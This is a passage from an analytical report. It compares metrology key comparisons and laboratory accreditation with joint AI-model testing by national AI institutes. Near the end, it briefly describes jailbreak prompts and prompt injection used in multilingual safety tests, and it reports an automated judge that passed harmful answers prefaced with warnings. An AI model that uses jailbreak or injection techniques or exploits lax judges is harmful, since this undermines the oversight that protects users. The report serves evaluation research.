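The presentation also shows a case in which institutes kept their claims despite poor results. Thirteen institutes compared their calibrations of platinum thermometers, including at the freezing point of zinc. At that temperature, five deviated from the reference value by more than the expanded uncertainty of the comparison. The table shows four of the five, with NIST for contrast. The last column gives the uncertainty each institute promises its customers.

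| Institute | Deviation (mK) | Expanded uncertainty (mK) | Absolute E_n | Uncertainty in published CMC (mK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSL (Netherlands) | 2.53 | 1.04 | 2.43 | 0.9 |
| NPL (United Kingdom) | −1.78 | 0.64 | 2.78 | 0.90 |
| PTB (Germany) | 1.69 | 1.23 | 1.37 | 1.3 |
| NMIA (Australia) | −1.07 | 0.64 | 1.67 | 0.5 |
| NIST (United States) | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

VSL's deviation was almost three times its published uncertainty, and NPL's and NMIA's were about twice theirs. The regional organisations then ran more comparisons and looked for possible causes. By May 2026 the working group had concluded that this work confirmed the existing CMCs.

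That conclusion may be correct. Thermometers can change when they travel, and the group is considering repeating the comparison with cells of freezing metal instead. But Bojkovski gives no figures from the follow-up work, and the group that accepted the explanation represents the same regional organisations whose members' claims were in doubt. The institutes finished measuring in 2015 and the report appeared in 2023. That delay is harder to defend, because for about eight years customers could see the claims in the database but not the results that conflicted with them.

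### How thorough the reviews are

Reviewing takes time from experts who have their own laboratories to run, and the regions review very different shares of the claims they receive. Over a recent twelve-month period, the Asia-Pacific organisation reviewed 87% of the claims it received from other regions, compared with 62% for Europe, 34% for the Americas and 19% for the Gulf. Some of this difference is deliberate, because several specialist committees divide the work to avoid duplication, and Henson says that at least one other region must review every claim. However, the organisation for the Americas did not reply to 716 of the 1,242 requests it received, which does not look like a planned division of work.

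The JCRB's executive secretary, Yamazawa (2025), explains in *JCRB Report* that when no region replies, the platform gives the regions three more weeks, but that claims were still "slipping through" without a response or a vote from any region. The only real check on those claims is the review by the institute's own region, which can also fail. Bojkovski mentions claims from the Americas, drafted by a former chair in the regional organisation, that reached the second round without a proper regional review.

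Evidence also gets old. About 100 comparisons are still incomplete after more than five years. One in thermometry began its measurements in 2006 and is still at the first draft, and the scientist at the pilot laboratory has warned that it may be abandoned after they retire. Another thermometry comparison was finished on time, but its results are now 25 years old. Bojkovski asks whether the CMCs that rely on it are still valid, since a laboratory's equipment, staff and even location may have changed. The chemists address this by re-examining their published claims on a ten-year cycle, according to BIPM.

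### The workload and the 2015–2016 review

The directors of the leading institutes had expected a lot of work in the early years, but Henson writes that they had not foreseen how far the arrangement would keep growing, with new members, new fields such as chemistry, and more claims. Most of the work falls on a few institutes, which pilot the comparisons and supply the reviewers. Participation is also unequal. By April 2022, Germany had taken part in 798 of the 1,767 registered comparisons, according to AIST's *CIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement*, a page from Japan's metrology institute.

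A workshop in October 2015 set up a working group to look for savings. Its report, CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group on the Implementation and Operation* (2016), says the total effort should not rise and should fall where possible. The group proposed limiting most travelling comparisons to about three institutes per region and interpreting each result as widely as technically reasonable. It wanted institutes to combine similar claims of calibration and measurement capabilities (CMCs) in tables or formulas. It also wanted them to judge themselves by the share of their services that CMCs covered, because counting CMCs rewarded institutes for splitting them up. Finally, it asked for a new database with a web-based review system.

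The group wanted to reduce the work of review without accepting weaker evidence. It said the arrangement should keep its high quality and integrity "so as not to undermine the effort invested over 15 years". Its most radical proposal was to match the depth of review to the risk, and even to skip the second round where justified. It described this as weighing the cost of reviews against the harm that incorrect entries would do to the integrity of the whole arrangement. The chemistry committee had already decided to keep its second round, because not every region had enough experts to review chemistry claims properly.

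Many of these proposals are now in the rules, which BIPM reissued in January 2021 (*Revised CIPM MRA documents*, 2021). It is less clear how much work they saved. Going by AIST's figures, institutes registered about 80 new comparisons a year from 2011 to 2016 and about 60 a year from then until April 2022, though the pandemic may account for part of the drop. The number of CMCs has grown from about 24,000 in 2015 to 26,446, even though combining claims reduces the count. The low response rates described above suggest that reviewers are still overstretched.

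### Evidence of economic value

BIPM commissioned the consultancy KPMG to estimate what the arrangement was worth. KPMG surveyed the national institutes and interviewed leading organisations, and BIPM's *Evolving needs for metrology* summarises the study. KPMG estimated that each institute saved about €75,000 for every other institute it had mutual recognition with, compared with arranging recognition in pairs, and that all the institutes together saved about €85 million a year.

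The survey respondents knew their own costs, so the figure per pair may be roughly right. The €85 million total is weaker evidence. BIPM itself says that recognition on this scale would have been prohibitively expensive without a central arrangement, so institutes would have made fewer agreements and never spent most of that money. The study also came too early to count the lasting workload that led to the 2015 review.

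A much larger figure, €4.2 billion a year, is an estimate of the benefit to trade. Twenty-eight of the participating countries exported goods worth about €4.2 trillion to each other in 2000, and the calculation assumes that the CIPM MRA produced a net benefit of 0.1% of that amount. Nobody measured that percentage, and if it were really 0.01%, the benefit would be €420 million. The calculation shows that even a tiny effect on trade would be valuable, but it is not evidence that the CIPM MRA had one.

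Henson reports three cases from the Korean institute, KRISS, with savings of $16 million, $11 million and $5 million. The $11 million case is probably the Daewoo contract. In the largest, a Korean manufacturer was building two offshore platforms for use in Russia, with some 10,000 measuring instruments that had to be traceable to Russian standards. Russia's institute accepted calibration in Korea because both countries belonged to the arrangement. These cases show that the arrangement can save a company millions of dollars, but KRISS has an interest in advertising successes, and three examples are weak evidence of the average benefit.

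The strongest argument for a central arrangement is probably the number of separate agreements it replaces. From the early 1980s, the institutes of the large trading nations each made their own agreements with NIST, because American regulators insisted on traceability to it. The CIPM worried that such agreements would become too numerous to manage, and that small countries lacked the commercial weight to get any. The national institutes of the 38 member states that signed in 1999 would have needed 703 agreements to cover every pair. The ten members of the AI institutes' Network would need only 45, so they have less to gain from a central arrangement until many more countries join.

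## How laboratories and AI testers are accredited across borders

The CIPM MRA covers a few hundred institutes, but ordinary laboratories do most of the world's testing and calibration. BIPM's page on the merged organisation Global ACI, *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, gives the number of accredited testing and calibration laboratories as more than 70,000. That is too many for them all to compare results with each other as the metrology institutes do, so accreditation bodies check whether laboratories are competent, and then check each other.

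### Assessing a laboratory

A laboratory in Kenya might test green beans for pesticide residues so that a farm can export them to Germany. The laboratory asks an accreditation body to accredit it to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. Its application lists a scope, such as testing fresh vegetables for 40 named pesticides by a particular method. Accreditation covers only that scope, so the laboratory's tests for bacteria would remain unaccredited.

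The accreditation body sends assessors, at least one of whom should know pesticide analysis well. They check that the laboratory has validated its method, which means showing that the method works when its own staff use it. The laboratory might add 0.10 mg of a pesticide to each kilogram of clean beans and run the test ten times. If the results average 0.09 mg, the method finds about 90% of the pesticide, and the laboratory has to correct for the shortfall or allow for it in the uncertainty. The assessors also watch staff at work and compare their training records with the tasks they perform. They may pick an old report and follow it back to the raw data, the label on the sample and the calibration certificate of the balance. The traceability chain from that certificate should lead to a national institute with a suitable CMC.

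ISO/IEC 17025 is more flexible about uncertainty than the rules for key comparisons. A testing laboratory must evaluate its measurement uncertainty, but if the method does not allow a rigorous calculation, the laboratory can estimate it from theory or from experience with the method. The standard can therefore be used for tests without a neat physical model, which probably include most tests of AI.

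The laboratory must also monitor its performance against that of other laboratories, as Chapetta, das Neves and Machado (2021), in *Quantitative Metrics for Performance Monitoring of Software Code Analysis Accredited Testing Laboratories*, explain. The usual way to do this is proficiency testing. An organiser sends portions of the same batch of beans to many laboratories and scores each result against an assigned value, usually with a *z* score:

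*z* = (*x* − *X*)/*σ*

Here *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the assigned value and *σ* is the spread that the organiser considers acceptable. A score between −2 and 2 is normally satisfactory, and one beyond ±3 is unsatisfactory. If the assigned value is 0.10 mg/kg and *σ* is 0.02, a laboratory that reports 0.15 scores 2.5, which is a warning. Unlike an E_n score, a *z* score does not improve when a laboratory overstates its uncertainty, because *σ* is the same for every laboratory.

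*Accreditation Programme*, from New Zealand's accreditation body IANZ, describes proficiency tests as a complement to visits by technical experts. Experts on a visit can find an untrained analyst whose last result happened to be right, but they may miss a wrong result from a laboratory with perfect paperwork, which a proficiency test can reveal. But the laboratory usually knows which sample is the test and can take extra care with it.

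### Evaluating the accreditation body

Accreditation bodies must meet their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and bodies from other countries evaluate whether they do. Six regional groups, including AFRAC in Africa and EA in Europe, organise most of these peer evaluations. Evaluators from outside each region examine the regional group itself. A German buyer can therefore rely on the Kenyan bean test even though no German has visited the laboratory, because AFRAC's evaluators would have examined the laboratory's accreditation body and evaluators from other regions would have examined AFRAC.

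The latest rules are in IAF/ILAC (2025), *Requirements and Procedures for Evaluation of an Accreditation Body*. The accreditation body first assesses itself and gives the evaluation team its documents at least three months before the visit, which should preferably take no more than a week. The evaluators read files on past assessments and check whether each assessor had the right expertise for the laboratory. They also accompany the body's assessors to laboratories and watch them work, which the rules call witnessing. The whole process repeats every four years.

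Because the members evaluate each other, evaluators might go easy on a body that will soon evaluate their own. The rules therefore exclude anyone who has worked for the body or advised it in the previous three years. Most of the team must be new since the last evaluation, and preferably no more than two evaluators should come from any one economy. Independent reviewers then examine the team's report, and a separate group makes the decision without the evaluators.

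The evaluators can see only a small sample of the body's work. EA (2026), reporting to Global ACI on the second half of 2025, counts more than 35,000 accreditations under its agreement. The agreement has been signed by 44 accreditation bodies, which average about 800 accreditations each. Evaluators should generally witness one assessment for each standard, and EA's agreement covers ten types of work, so a full evaluation might include about ten witnessed assessments, or just over 1% of an average body's accreditations. After a risk analysis, a regional group can limit witnessing to half of the standards if it covers the rest next time. The body also draws up the list from which the team picks assessments to witness, though the team leader sets the criteria.

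### From a bad finding to suspension

An accreditation body can suspend a laboratory, withdraw its accreditation or reduce its scope. *Suspensions and Withdrawals*, from the American accreditation body A2LA, lists an assessor's findings on technical competence, unpaid fees and flagrant violations of the requirements as grounds for suspension. In Britain, a suspended organisation is usually expected to regain its accreditation within three months, or within nine in exceptional cases. According to its *Sanctions* page, the United Kingdom's accreditation body, UKAS, imposed total suspensions on five organisations between July and September 2026, three of them testing or medical laboratories. It also withdrew all accreditation from one testing laboratory and one inspection body.

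Similar sanctions apply to accreditation bodies. After a peer evaluation, an accreditation body has to explain the cause of each problem and show that it has corrected it. If it does not do this in time, or if a problem is critical, the deciding group can suspend it for up to six months or remove it from the arrangement, for one type of work or for all, though the body can appeal. A suspended body may have to tell every laboratory it has accredited about the suspension and stop issuing accreditation documents that refer to the arrangement. Laboratories may therefore be harmed by their accreditor's failings even if their own work is sound, whereas a metrology institute that greys out a CMC affects only its own customers.

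Such outcomes seem to be uncommon. EA reports decisions on eight accreditation bodies in the second half of 2025, and all eight kept their status, partly because the process lets bodies correct problems before the decision. In the same period, EA ended the membership of San Marino's accreditation service, which it had already suspended, because the service no longer met the conditions for membership. EA also carried out "extraordinary evaluations" of the Italian and Croatian bodies, but does not explain why. Peer evaluation reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot judge whether bodies keep their status because they are good or because the evaluators are lenient.

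### Laboratories, certifiers and the 2026 merger

Until the end of 2025, two organisations ran the worldwide arrangements. ILAC's covered laboratories and inspection bodies, while that of the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) mainly covered certifiers. Both relied on ISO/IEC 17011 and peer evaluation, but the accredited organisations do different work:

| Earlier arrangement | Accredited organisation | Main standard | What it reports |
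|---|---|---|---|
| ILAC | Testing or calibration laboratory | ISO/IEC 17025 | A test result or measured value |
| ILAC | Inspection body | ISO/IEC 17020 | The condition of an item or installation |
| IAF | Management-system certifier | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | That an organisation runs itself in line with a standard |
| IAF | Product certifier | ISO/IEC 17065 | That a product meets stated requirements |

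Certifiers often rely on laboratories' results. A product certifier might use an accredited laboratory's test of a toy's paint, inspect the factory and then certify that the toy meets a safety standard.

ILAC and IAF agreed in 2019 to form a single organisation. Global ACI, a non-profit society registered in New Zealand, took over their work on 1 January 2026. According to Global ACI's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026), one recognition arrangement replaces the earlier two, and the merger should reduce duplicated work and make policies more consistent. The regional groups, peer evaluations and existing accreditations continue. Lithuania's entry in Global ACI's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Multilateral Recognition Arrangement Signatories* still lists January 2018 as the start of its recognition for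 testing.

The main change for regulators is in the wording of their rules. Global ACI's April letter, *Specifying the Use of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Accreditation* (2026), offers them a model clause requiring results and certificates to come from bodies whose accreditor has signed the new arrangement "for the relevant standard and scope". A regulator who adopts this clause does not have to name or inspect any foreign laboratories. Rules that mention ILAC or IAF can stay in force for now, and accredited organisations can probably use the old marks until January 2029. ILAC and IAF will formally continue to exist until then to protect those marks.

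EA raised several concerns about the constitution of the new organisation formed by the merger, especially from a European perspective, and expected a revised version in April 2026.

### Competence instead of a particular result

UKAS tells its customers that signatories accept each other's accredited reports as "technically equivalent", and sums this up as "Accredited once, accepted everywhere". The formal wording is weaker. Signatories agree to follow the terms "to the best of our ability", and IAF's *Policies and Procedures for a MLA* (2023) claimed only that certificates under its arrangement "can be recognized worldwide".

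Unlike recognition under the CIPM MRA, accreditation covers a laboratory's competence and not a particular measured value. Suppose the legal limit for a pesticide is 0.10 mg/kg, and two accredited laboratories report 0.08 and 0.12 for the same beans. Only the first result would allow the shipment. Both laboratories could keep their accreditation, and the arrangement would not help the buyer decide between the two results.

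A buyer can also find out less about an accredited laboratory than about a metrology institute. Key comparison reports name each institute, but organisers of proficiency tests normally identify laboratories only by a code, so the buyer can see a laboratory's scope of accreditation but not its scores.

### Do accredited laboratories agree better?

Proficiency tests include laboratories with and without accreditation, so researchers can compare the two groups. Mathieson, Wood and colleagues (2008), in *The relationship between accreditation status and performance in a proficiency test*, did this with 50 sets of results from FAPAS, a large scheme for food laboratories. After excluding outliers, they found no difference in average or spread beyond what chance could explain. But outliers were about twice as common among results from non-accredited methods. Accreditation may therefore help to prevent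 blunders without making competent laboratories agree more closely.

In medical testing, accreditation has been linked to fewer errors on some tests but not on others. Tack, Schuuring and colleagues (2018), in *Accreditation, setting and experience as indicators to assure quality*, analysed results from laboratories that tested tumour samples for genetic changes that affect treatment. For the lung cancer gene *EGFR*, accredited laboratories made about 45% fewer errors than others. For *NRAS*, a gene that matters in bowel cancer, they made about half as many errors in 2013 and 2014, when the test was new, but the difference was no longer statistically significant over the period to 2016. For two other markers, *ALK* and *ROS1*, accreditation had no significant effect on errors. With one method for *ROS1*, accredited laboratories failed to reach a conclusion more than twice as often, possibly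 because they were more cautious about reporting a wrong result.

Tack and colleagues also found that laboratories accredited specifically for *EGFR* testing did not make significantly fewer errors than those accredited only for other tests. If this holds more widely, the benefit of accreditation comes from good general habits as much as from an assessor's check of the particular test.

Experience may matter more than accreditation. *External Quality Assessment of Molecular Testing for HLA-B∗58:01 Allele in Shanghai* (2026), which covers tests for a gene variant that makes a common gout drug dangerous, found no significant difference between accredited and non-accredited laboratories. But in the first round, all 13 laboratories that had taken part in such assessments before got the best score, while only one of the four newcomers did. If experience made no difference, a gap this large would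 arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The newcomers that had made errors then corrected their procedures and passed the later rounds.

None of these studies assigned accreditation at random, so they may overstate its effect if good laboratories are more likely to apply for it. They may also understate it, because *Organisation of Multi-Mycotoxin Proficiency Tests*, on tests for fungal toxins in food, points out that many non-accredited laboratories already work to similar standards. It found good results with both accredited and non-accredited methods. The evidence supports expecting fewer gross errors from an accredited laboratory, but not expecting two accredited laboratories to report the same number.

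### Weaknesses and reforms

Accreditation depends on the judgement of individual assessors, who may be stricter in one programme than in another. Controllab, a proficiency-testing company, found differences in performance between medical laboratories accredited under different programmes. This is only weak evidence that some assessors are too lenient, because Controllab has a commercial interest in such comparisons and the programmes may attract different laboratories. To make peer evaluators more consistent, the 2025 rules require regular exchanges of experience, feedback after evaluations and a reassessment of each evaluator's competence at least every five years. Penalties could also differ between countries, and IAF (2010) issued a mandatory document to harmonise the sanctions that accreditation bodies impose.

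Commercial pressure is harder to remove. Companies pay the laboratories and certifiers that judge them, and those organisations often pay their accreditation body. In the United States, several accreditation bodies compete, so a laboratory that dislikes a strict one can apply to another. The European Union's Regulation 765/2008 allows each member state only one national accreditation body and forbids these bodies to compete. This removes the temptation to attract customers by being lenient, but leaves a laboratory with little choice if its national body is slow or incompetent.

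Accreditors have also had to deal with fraud. Under ISO/IEC 17011, an accreditation body must begin withdrawing accreditation if an organisation commits fraud, conceals information or deliberately provides false information, according to ANAB's *Termination or Withdrawal Due to Fraud, Concealment, False Information*. IAF also created CertSearch, a database in which buyers can check certificates. Accreditation bodies must report when they suspend a certifier listed there, according to IAF CertSearch's *Suspension of accreditation*. Buyers can use such a database to detect a forged certificate or one from a suspended certifier, but not a genuine certificate that a careless auditor should never have issued.

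### Accredited certification of AI management

Accreditation already reaches AI companies, mainly through certifiers. ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for AI management systems, covers how an organisation governs its AI work, including its policies, risk management and efforts to improve. A company hires a certifier to audit it against this standard. The certifier is accredited under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for auditing AI management systems.

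The Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025) announced accreditation for certifiers of AI management systems in February 2025, when ISO/IEC 42006 was still a final draft. That November, EA made the published version mandatory for its members. In the same month, the British certifier BSI (2025) announced that it was the first to be accredited for this work by UKAS. The Dutch accreditation body had already accredited it. BSI also warned of a "wild west" of unchecked AI audits, though it sells accredited audits and so benefits from that warning.

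A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 gives little information about what a model can do. An auditor might ask who approves a release, how the company assesses the risk that criminals will misuse the model, and what it did after the last incident. The auditor would look for evidence that staff follow these procedures, but would not normally run the model on hacking exercises. Two companies could therefore hold the same certificate even if only one of their models could hack into a bank. A company could also follow its procedure faithfully while using a test that fails to draw out everything the model can do.

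The certificate could still give an AI institute evidence about a developer's record-keeping, such as whether the developer can identify exactly which version of a model it tested. In the CIPM MRA, a quality system plays a similar supporting role alongside comparison results.

### Singapore's accreditation of AI testers

Singapore has gone further by accrediting companies that test AI systems themselves. The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of the government's media and technology regulator, IMDA, runs the AI Tester Accreditation Programme, which a minister announced on 18 May 2026 (Singapore Economic Development Board [EDB], 2026). The foundation said the programme was needed because businesses could not easily find capable testers without a clear definition of a qualified tester.

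The programme started on 14 October with five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Chee (2026) reports in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* that the evaluations cover the firms' testing competence, track record, capacity to deliver and financial sustainability.

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, published before the programme's launch, sets out the criteria for accreditation. For the technical part, the foundation checks the specific testing services a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit, a guide to testing applications built on large language models. Firms must also show a commitment to doing business in Singapore. This requirement makes sense for a programme meant to build a local industry, but it is unrelated to how well a firm tests and could exclude a competent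 foreign tester.

Accreditation lasts 12 months and costs nothing. The short term suits a field that changes quickly, because the foundation can update its requirements at each renewal. Charging no fees removes one source of commercial pressure. However, the foundation also promises to introduce accredited firms to potential customers, so it promotes the firms it judges.

IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said at the programme's launch that accreditation does not mean a firm can test every type of AI system, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). Each firm is accredited for particular competencies, much as a laboratory is accredited for a particular scope. The foundation adds that accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is safe. An assessment covers the system as it was when assessed, not later updates, new risks or problems that arise when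 a customer connects the system to other software. The customer remains responsible for any risk that is left.

The foundation's published criteria do not mention ISO/IEC 17025, proficiency testing, measurement uncertainty or any recognition arrangement. The Singapore Accreditation Council, which accredits the ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, is a separate organisation. To bring the programme into Global ACI's arrangement, the foundation would have to pass peer evaluation as an accreditation body or leave accreditation to a body that has already passed. For now, the programme appears to be purely national, so a foreign regulator that wanted to rely on one of the five firms would have to trust the foundation's judgement or do its own assessment of the firm.

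The programme also addresses a different problem from the AI institutes. Its customers are mostly businesses that want to know whether a hospital chatbot or a recruitment tool works safely, while the institutes help governments find out whether a new model can plan a cyberattack. Singapore has separately proposed an international standard for testing methods, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which a later section covers.

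### An ISO/IEC 17025 laboratory for AI models

It is hard to find a laboratory with ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation for testing what advanced AI models can do. The standard allows it, since it covers testing of any kind. But assessors would need a validated method to check, and accreditors are still working out how to assess this kind of work. European co-operation for Accreditation (EA) has set up a working group to find gaps and develop a common approach to accrediting organisations that assess AI systems. Britain has started with the people who do the work. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), a new government-backed consortium will spend its first year on tasks such as a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for AI assurance practitioners.

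Ordinary software testing is the nearest precedent for accrediting AI testers. Accredited laboratories already check the security of cryptographic products and the software inside measuring instruments, although Chapetta and colleagues write that several requirements of ISO/IEC 17025 need to be reinterpreted for such work. Software requirements are often ambiguous, and the result depends heavily on the tester's skill. As of 2021, Chapetta and colleagues knew of no formal method of proficiency testing for these laboratories. Two American accreditation programmes for security testing and the French agency that licenses similar laboratories reported none.

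Chapetta and colleagues, two of whom worked at Brazil's national metrology institute, therefore organised two comparisons of accredited software laboratories. In one, the laboratories received a program and had to write tests that ran the same lines of code as the organisers' hidden reference tests. The other used "mutants", copies of a program that each contained one small change. A laboratory's score was the percentage of mutants that its tests could tell apart from the original. One of the comparisons became the first proficiency test for code analysis in the international register of such tests.

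Organisers can give software testers a numerical score, but this does not show that the testers would reach the same verdict on a real product. Chapetta and colleagues acknowledge that software engineers have not agreed on how to establish that a metric measures what it should. A laboratory might be good at catching artificial mutants and still miss a serious flaw in a smart meter. AI testers would face the same difficulty, and the models they test can also give different answers to the same question.

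The software precedent also shows that accreditation can come long before good evidence that laboratories' results agree, and the recognition arrangement might not prevent this for AI. Global ACI's signature sheet lists Lithuania's accreditation body for "Testing" under ISO/IEC 17025, without distinguishing food testing from software testing. If that body accredited an AI laboratory, the laboratory's reports would apparently fall under the arrangement at once, although the peer evaluators who last assessed the body might never have seen an AI test. The 2025 rules do allow signatories to agree on extra requirements for a particular kind of work, so they could require a separate evaluation for AI testing before recognising any results.

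## What the joint tests by AI institutes have shown

Accreditation can show that a laboratory is competent, but not that two competent laboratories would report the same result. AI institutes can check directly whether their results agree if at least two of them run the same test on the same model and publish their scores. Network members have held three joint exercises, and only the one in November 2024 met this condition.

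| Exercise | Test | Institutes that ran the models | Scores compared by institute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama exercise, November 2024 | Maths and reading questions | Singapore, UK, US | Yes |
| Llama exercise, November 2024 | Questions in 14 languages | US | No |
| Language exercise, February 2025 | Harmful requests in ten languages | Singapore; Japan and Australia each repeated one language | No |
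| Language exercise, February 2025 | Hacking tasks | UK | No |
| Agent exercise, July 2025 | Fraud and data leakage | Singapore; France and Korea ran variations | No |
| Agent exercise, July 2025 | Hacking tasks | UK, EU, Australia | No |

The models tested in these exercises are now outdated, so their scores don't show what current systems can do. But the exercises are still the best public evidence of how much the institutes' results differ, and why.

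### Three institutes test Llama 3.1

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released for anyone to download. They used two public benchmarks, or standard sets of questions. GSM8K contains grade-school maths word problems. SQuAD2.0 contains questions about short passages of text, including some with no answer in the passage, to test whether the model makes one up. Both benchmarks were probably too easy to distinguish between good models even then, but the institutes wanted to learn how to test together rather than to assess Llama. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described the exercise as a proof of concept for international testing.

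A GSM8K score is the percentage of answers that match the correct number exactly. The F1 score for SQuAD2.0 gives partial credit. If the correct answer is "northern France" and the model writes "northern France in 911", half of the model's words are correct (50% precision) and no correct word is missing (100% recall). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, here 67%.

| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | US | E_n, UK against US |
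|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (%) | 96.2 (at first 89.9) | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 1.0 |
| SQuAD2.0 (F1, %) | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | 9.4 |

The last column is this report's own calculation. It uses the E_n score from key comparisons, in which a value above 1 indicates disagreement. The Network does not explain its ± figures, but they match the standard errors expected from the number of questions. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a score of 94.8% has a standard error of √(0.948 × 0.052/1319), or 0.6 percentage points. The same formula gives 0.5 points for the American score.

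On GSM8K, the two institutes' results differ by 1.6 points. The expanded uncertainty of that difference is 2√(0.6² + 0.5²), or about 1.6 points, so the results are at the limit for agreement. On SQuAD2.0, the results differ by 9.4 points, with an expanded uncertainty of 1 point. If the ± figures were already expanded uncertainties, both E_n scores would double.

Singapore reported no uncertainty for its results, so nobody can calculate an E_n score for them. The organisers of a key comparison would have left the results out of their report for the same reason.

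### Why the scores differed

At first, the institutes' GSM8K results differed by more than five points, although all three gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight examples but reported 96.4% and 89.9%. The institutes then shared their code and output logs, read the model's answers together and found two causes of the difference.

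One was output parsing, the step in which a program extracts the final answer from the model's text. If the program looks for "18" and the model writes "$18.00", a careless parser could mark a correct answer wrong. The other was the limit on tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes. A model that reaches the limit halfway through its reasoning never gives an answer.

Fixing these problems raised Singapore's score by 6.3 points, or about 83 questions if Singapore used the full test. The correction was more than ten times as large as the other two institutes' standard errors. Those standard errors reflect only chance variation in which questions are in the test, and a faulty parser would hardly change them. A metrologist's uncertainty budget would have to include such faults as well.

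The institutes deliberately prompted the model in different ways on SQuAD2.0. The British institute gave it basic instructions and no examples. Singapore also gave basic instructions but added four examples, which may explain why its score was 4.2 points higher than the British one. The American institute gave no examples, but it asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time optimising detailed instructions. Because it changed the reasoning and the instructions together, the results do not show how much each contributed to its lead.

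The British institute measured how well the model reads with simple instructions, and the American institute measured how well it reads after someone has worked on the prompt. In metrological terms, these are different measurands, so an E_n of 9.4 does not mean that either institute made a mistake. The institutes dealt with this by looking at the spread of scores across prompting strategies, which describes the model better than any single score. But a foreign regulator who received only one of the three scores would not know that the spread was almost ten points.

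### A stricter test on shared questions

The E_n calculation above treats the two institutes' errors as independent, but both institutes used the same questions. If a benchmark happens to contain many hard questions, both scores fall and the difference between them hardly changes. The usual formula therefore overstates the uncertainty of the difference and makes agreement look better than it is.

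A paired test avoids this by comparing the results question by question. The British GSM8K score corresponds to about 69 wrong answers, and the American score to about 48. The Network has not published how many questions the model got wrong in both tests, so suppose it was 38. The model would then have failed 31 questions only in the British test and 10 only in the American one. The comparison depends only on these 41 questions, so the standard error of the difference is about √41/1319, or 0.5 percentage points, and E_n rises from 1.0 to about 1.6.

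On that assumption, the institutes' results would clearly differ on GSM8K too. The gap would still be small, and an obvious possible cause is that the British institute used different worked examples. The three institutes had each other's logs, so they could have run the paired test on the real answers.

### Debugging together

Metrologists would not have let Singapore correct its result this way. In a key comparison, an institute has to recheck an anomalous result without knowing the size or direction of the deviation, but Singapore's team could see both, along with the other institutes' code. The 0.2-point gap between its corrected score and the American one is therefore weak evidence that the two institutes would agree if they worked separately. Singapore's original score of 89.9% is better evidence of whether they would.

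The corrected score is probably closer to the truth, because parsing errors and cut-off answers are real faults, visible in the transcripts. However, the institutes looked for faults because their results differed. If all three had used the same faulty parser, their scores would have agreed and they would have had no reason to look.

Joint debugging suited the purpose of the exercise, and the Network published Singapore's original score next to the corrected one. An exercise meant to support recognition could also include joint debugging, as a separate step after each institute had submitted a final result without seeing the others'.

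In 2024, the institutes considered registering their methods before testing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science called this preregistration best practice in its 2026 guidance. It also advised evaluators to check early results against developers' scores or other published evaluations and to investigate large discrepancies. This is a sensible way to catch a badly configured model, but it makes later agreement between evaluators less informative.

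### Harmful requests in ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the next exercise, which the Network presented in Paris in February 2025. Its main part tested whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results.

The institutes took 699 English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. They translated all or some of them into nine languages, including French, Japanese, Telugu and Kiswahili, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. Singapore ran the prompts on two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, and a third model judged whether each answer was acceptable. People fluent in each language then graded the same answers.

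Human graders judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable, and 73.7% of the other's. Scores in most languages were slightly lower than in English, and none were lower by more than about 10 to 15 points. The report does not identify which model got which score. It describes both as having 20 to 30 billion parameters, which fits Gemma 2 27B but not the downloadable versions of Mistral Large, which had 123 billion. Either the stated size or the model name is wrong, and another institute would have to find out which before repeating the test.

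The automated judge and the human graders disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Often the answer began with a warning but still gave the harmful information, and the judge accepted it because of the warning.

These averages understate the problem, because most answers were harmless and easy to grade. In one Japanese set of 400 answers, human graders found 81 unacceptable, and the automated judge missed 40 of them. The judge rated about 90% of the answers acceptable, compared with about 80% for the human graders. Two institutes could therefore report scores ten points apart for the same answers if one used human graders and the other used an automated judge.

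Human grading was also an inconsistent reference. Korea's four reviewers often disagreed with each other and sometimes changed their own verdicts on a second look. The graders could also see which model had written an answer and what the automated judge had decided, so Japan's team recommended hiding this information in future.

Some differences came from the law. One prompt concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, whose copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so the Canadian graders had no copyright violation to assess. In Britain, where copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death, the same answer could still help someone break the law. Better training of graders would not remove this kind of disagreement, because the two countries' laws differ.

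### Repeat runs without a published comparison

One part of the language exercise came close to the design of a key comparison. Japan repeated Singapore's Japanese tests and Australia repeated its Mandarin tests, using the same settings but slightly different systems for running the models, to see whether those systems affected the results. But neither the main findings nor the Japanese and Mandarin chapters compare the repeat results with Singapore's. For example, Japan's chapter reports that prompt injection, which hides instructions in a model's input, worked on one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, but it does not give Singapore's figures for the same test.

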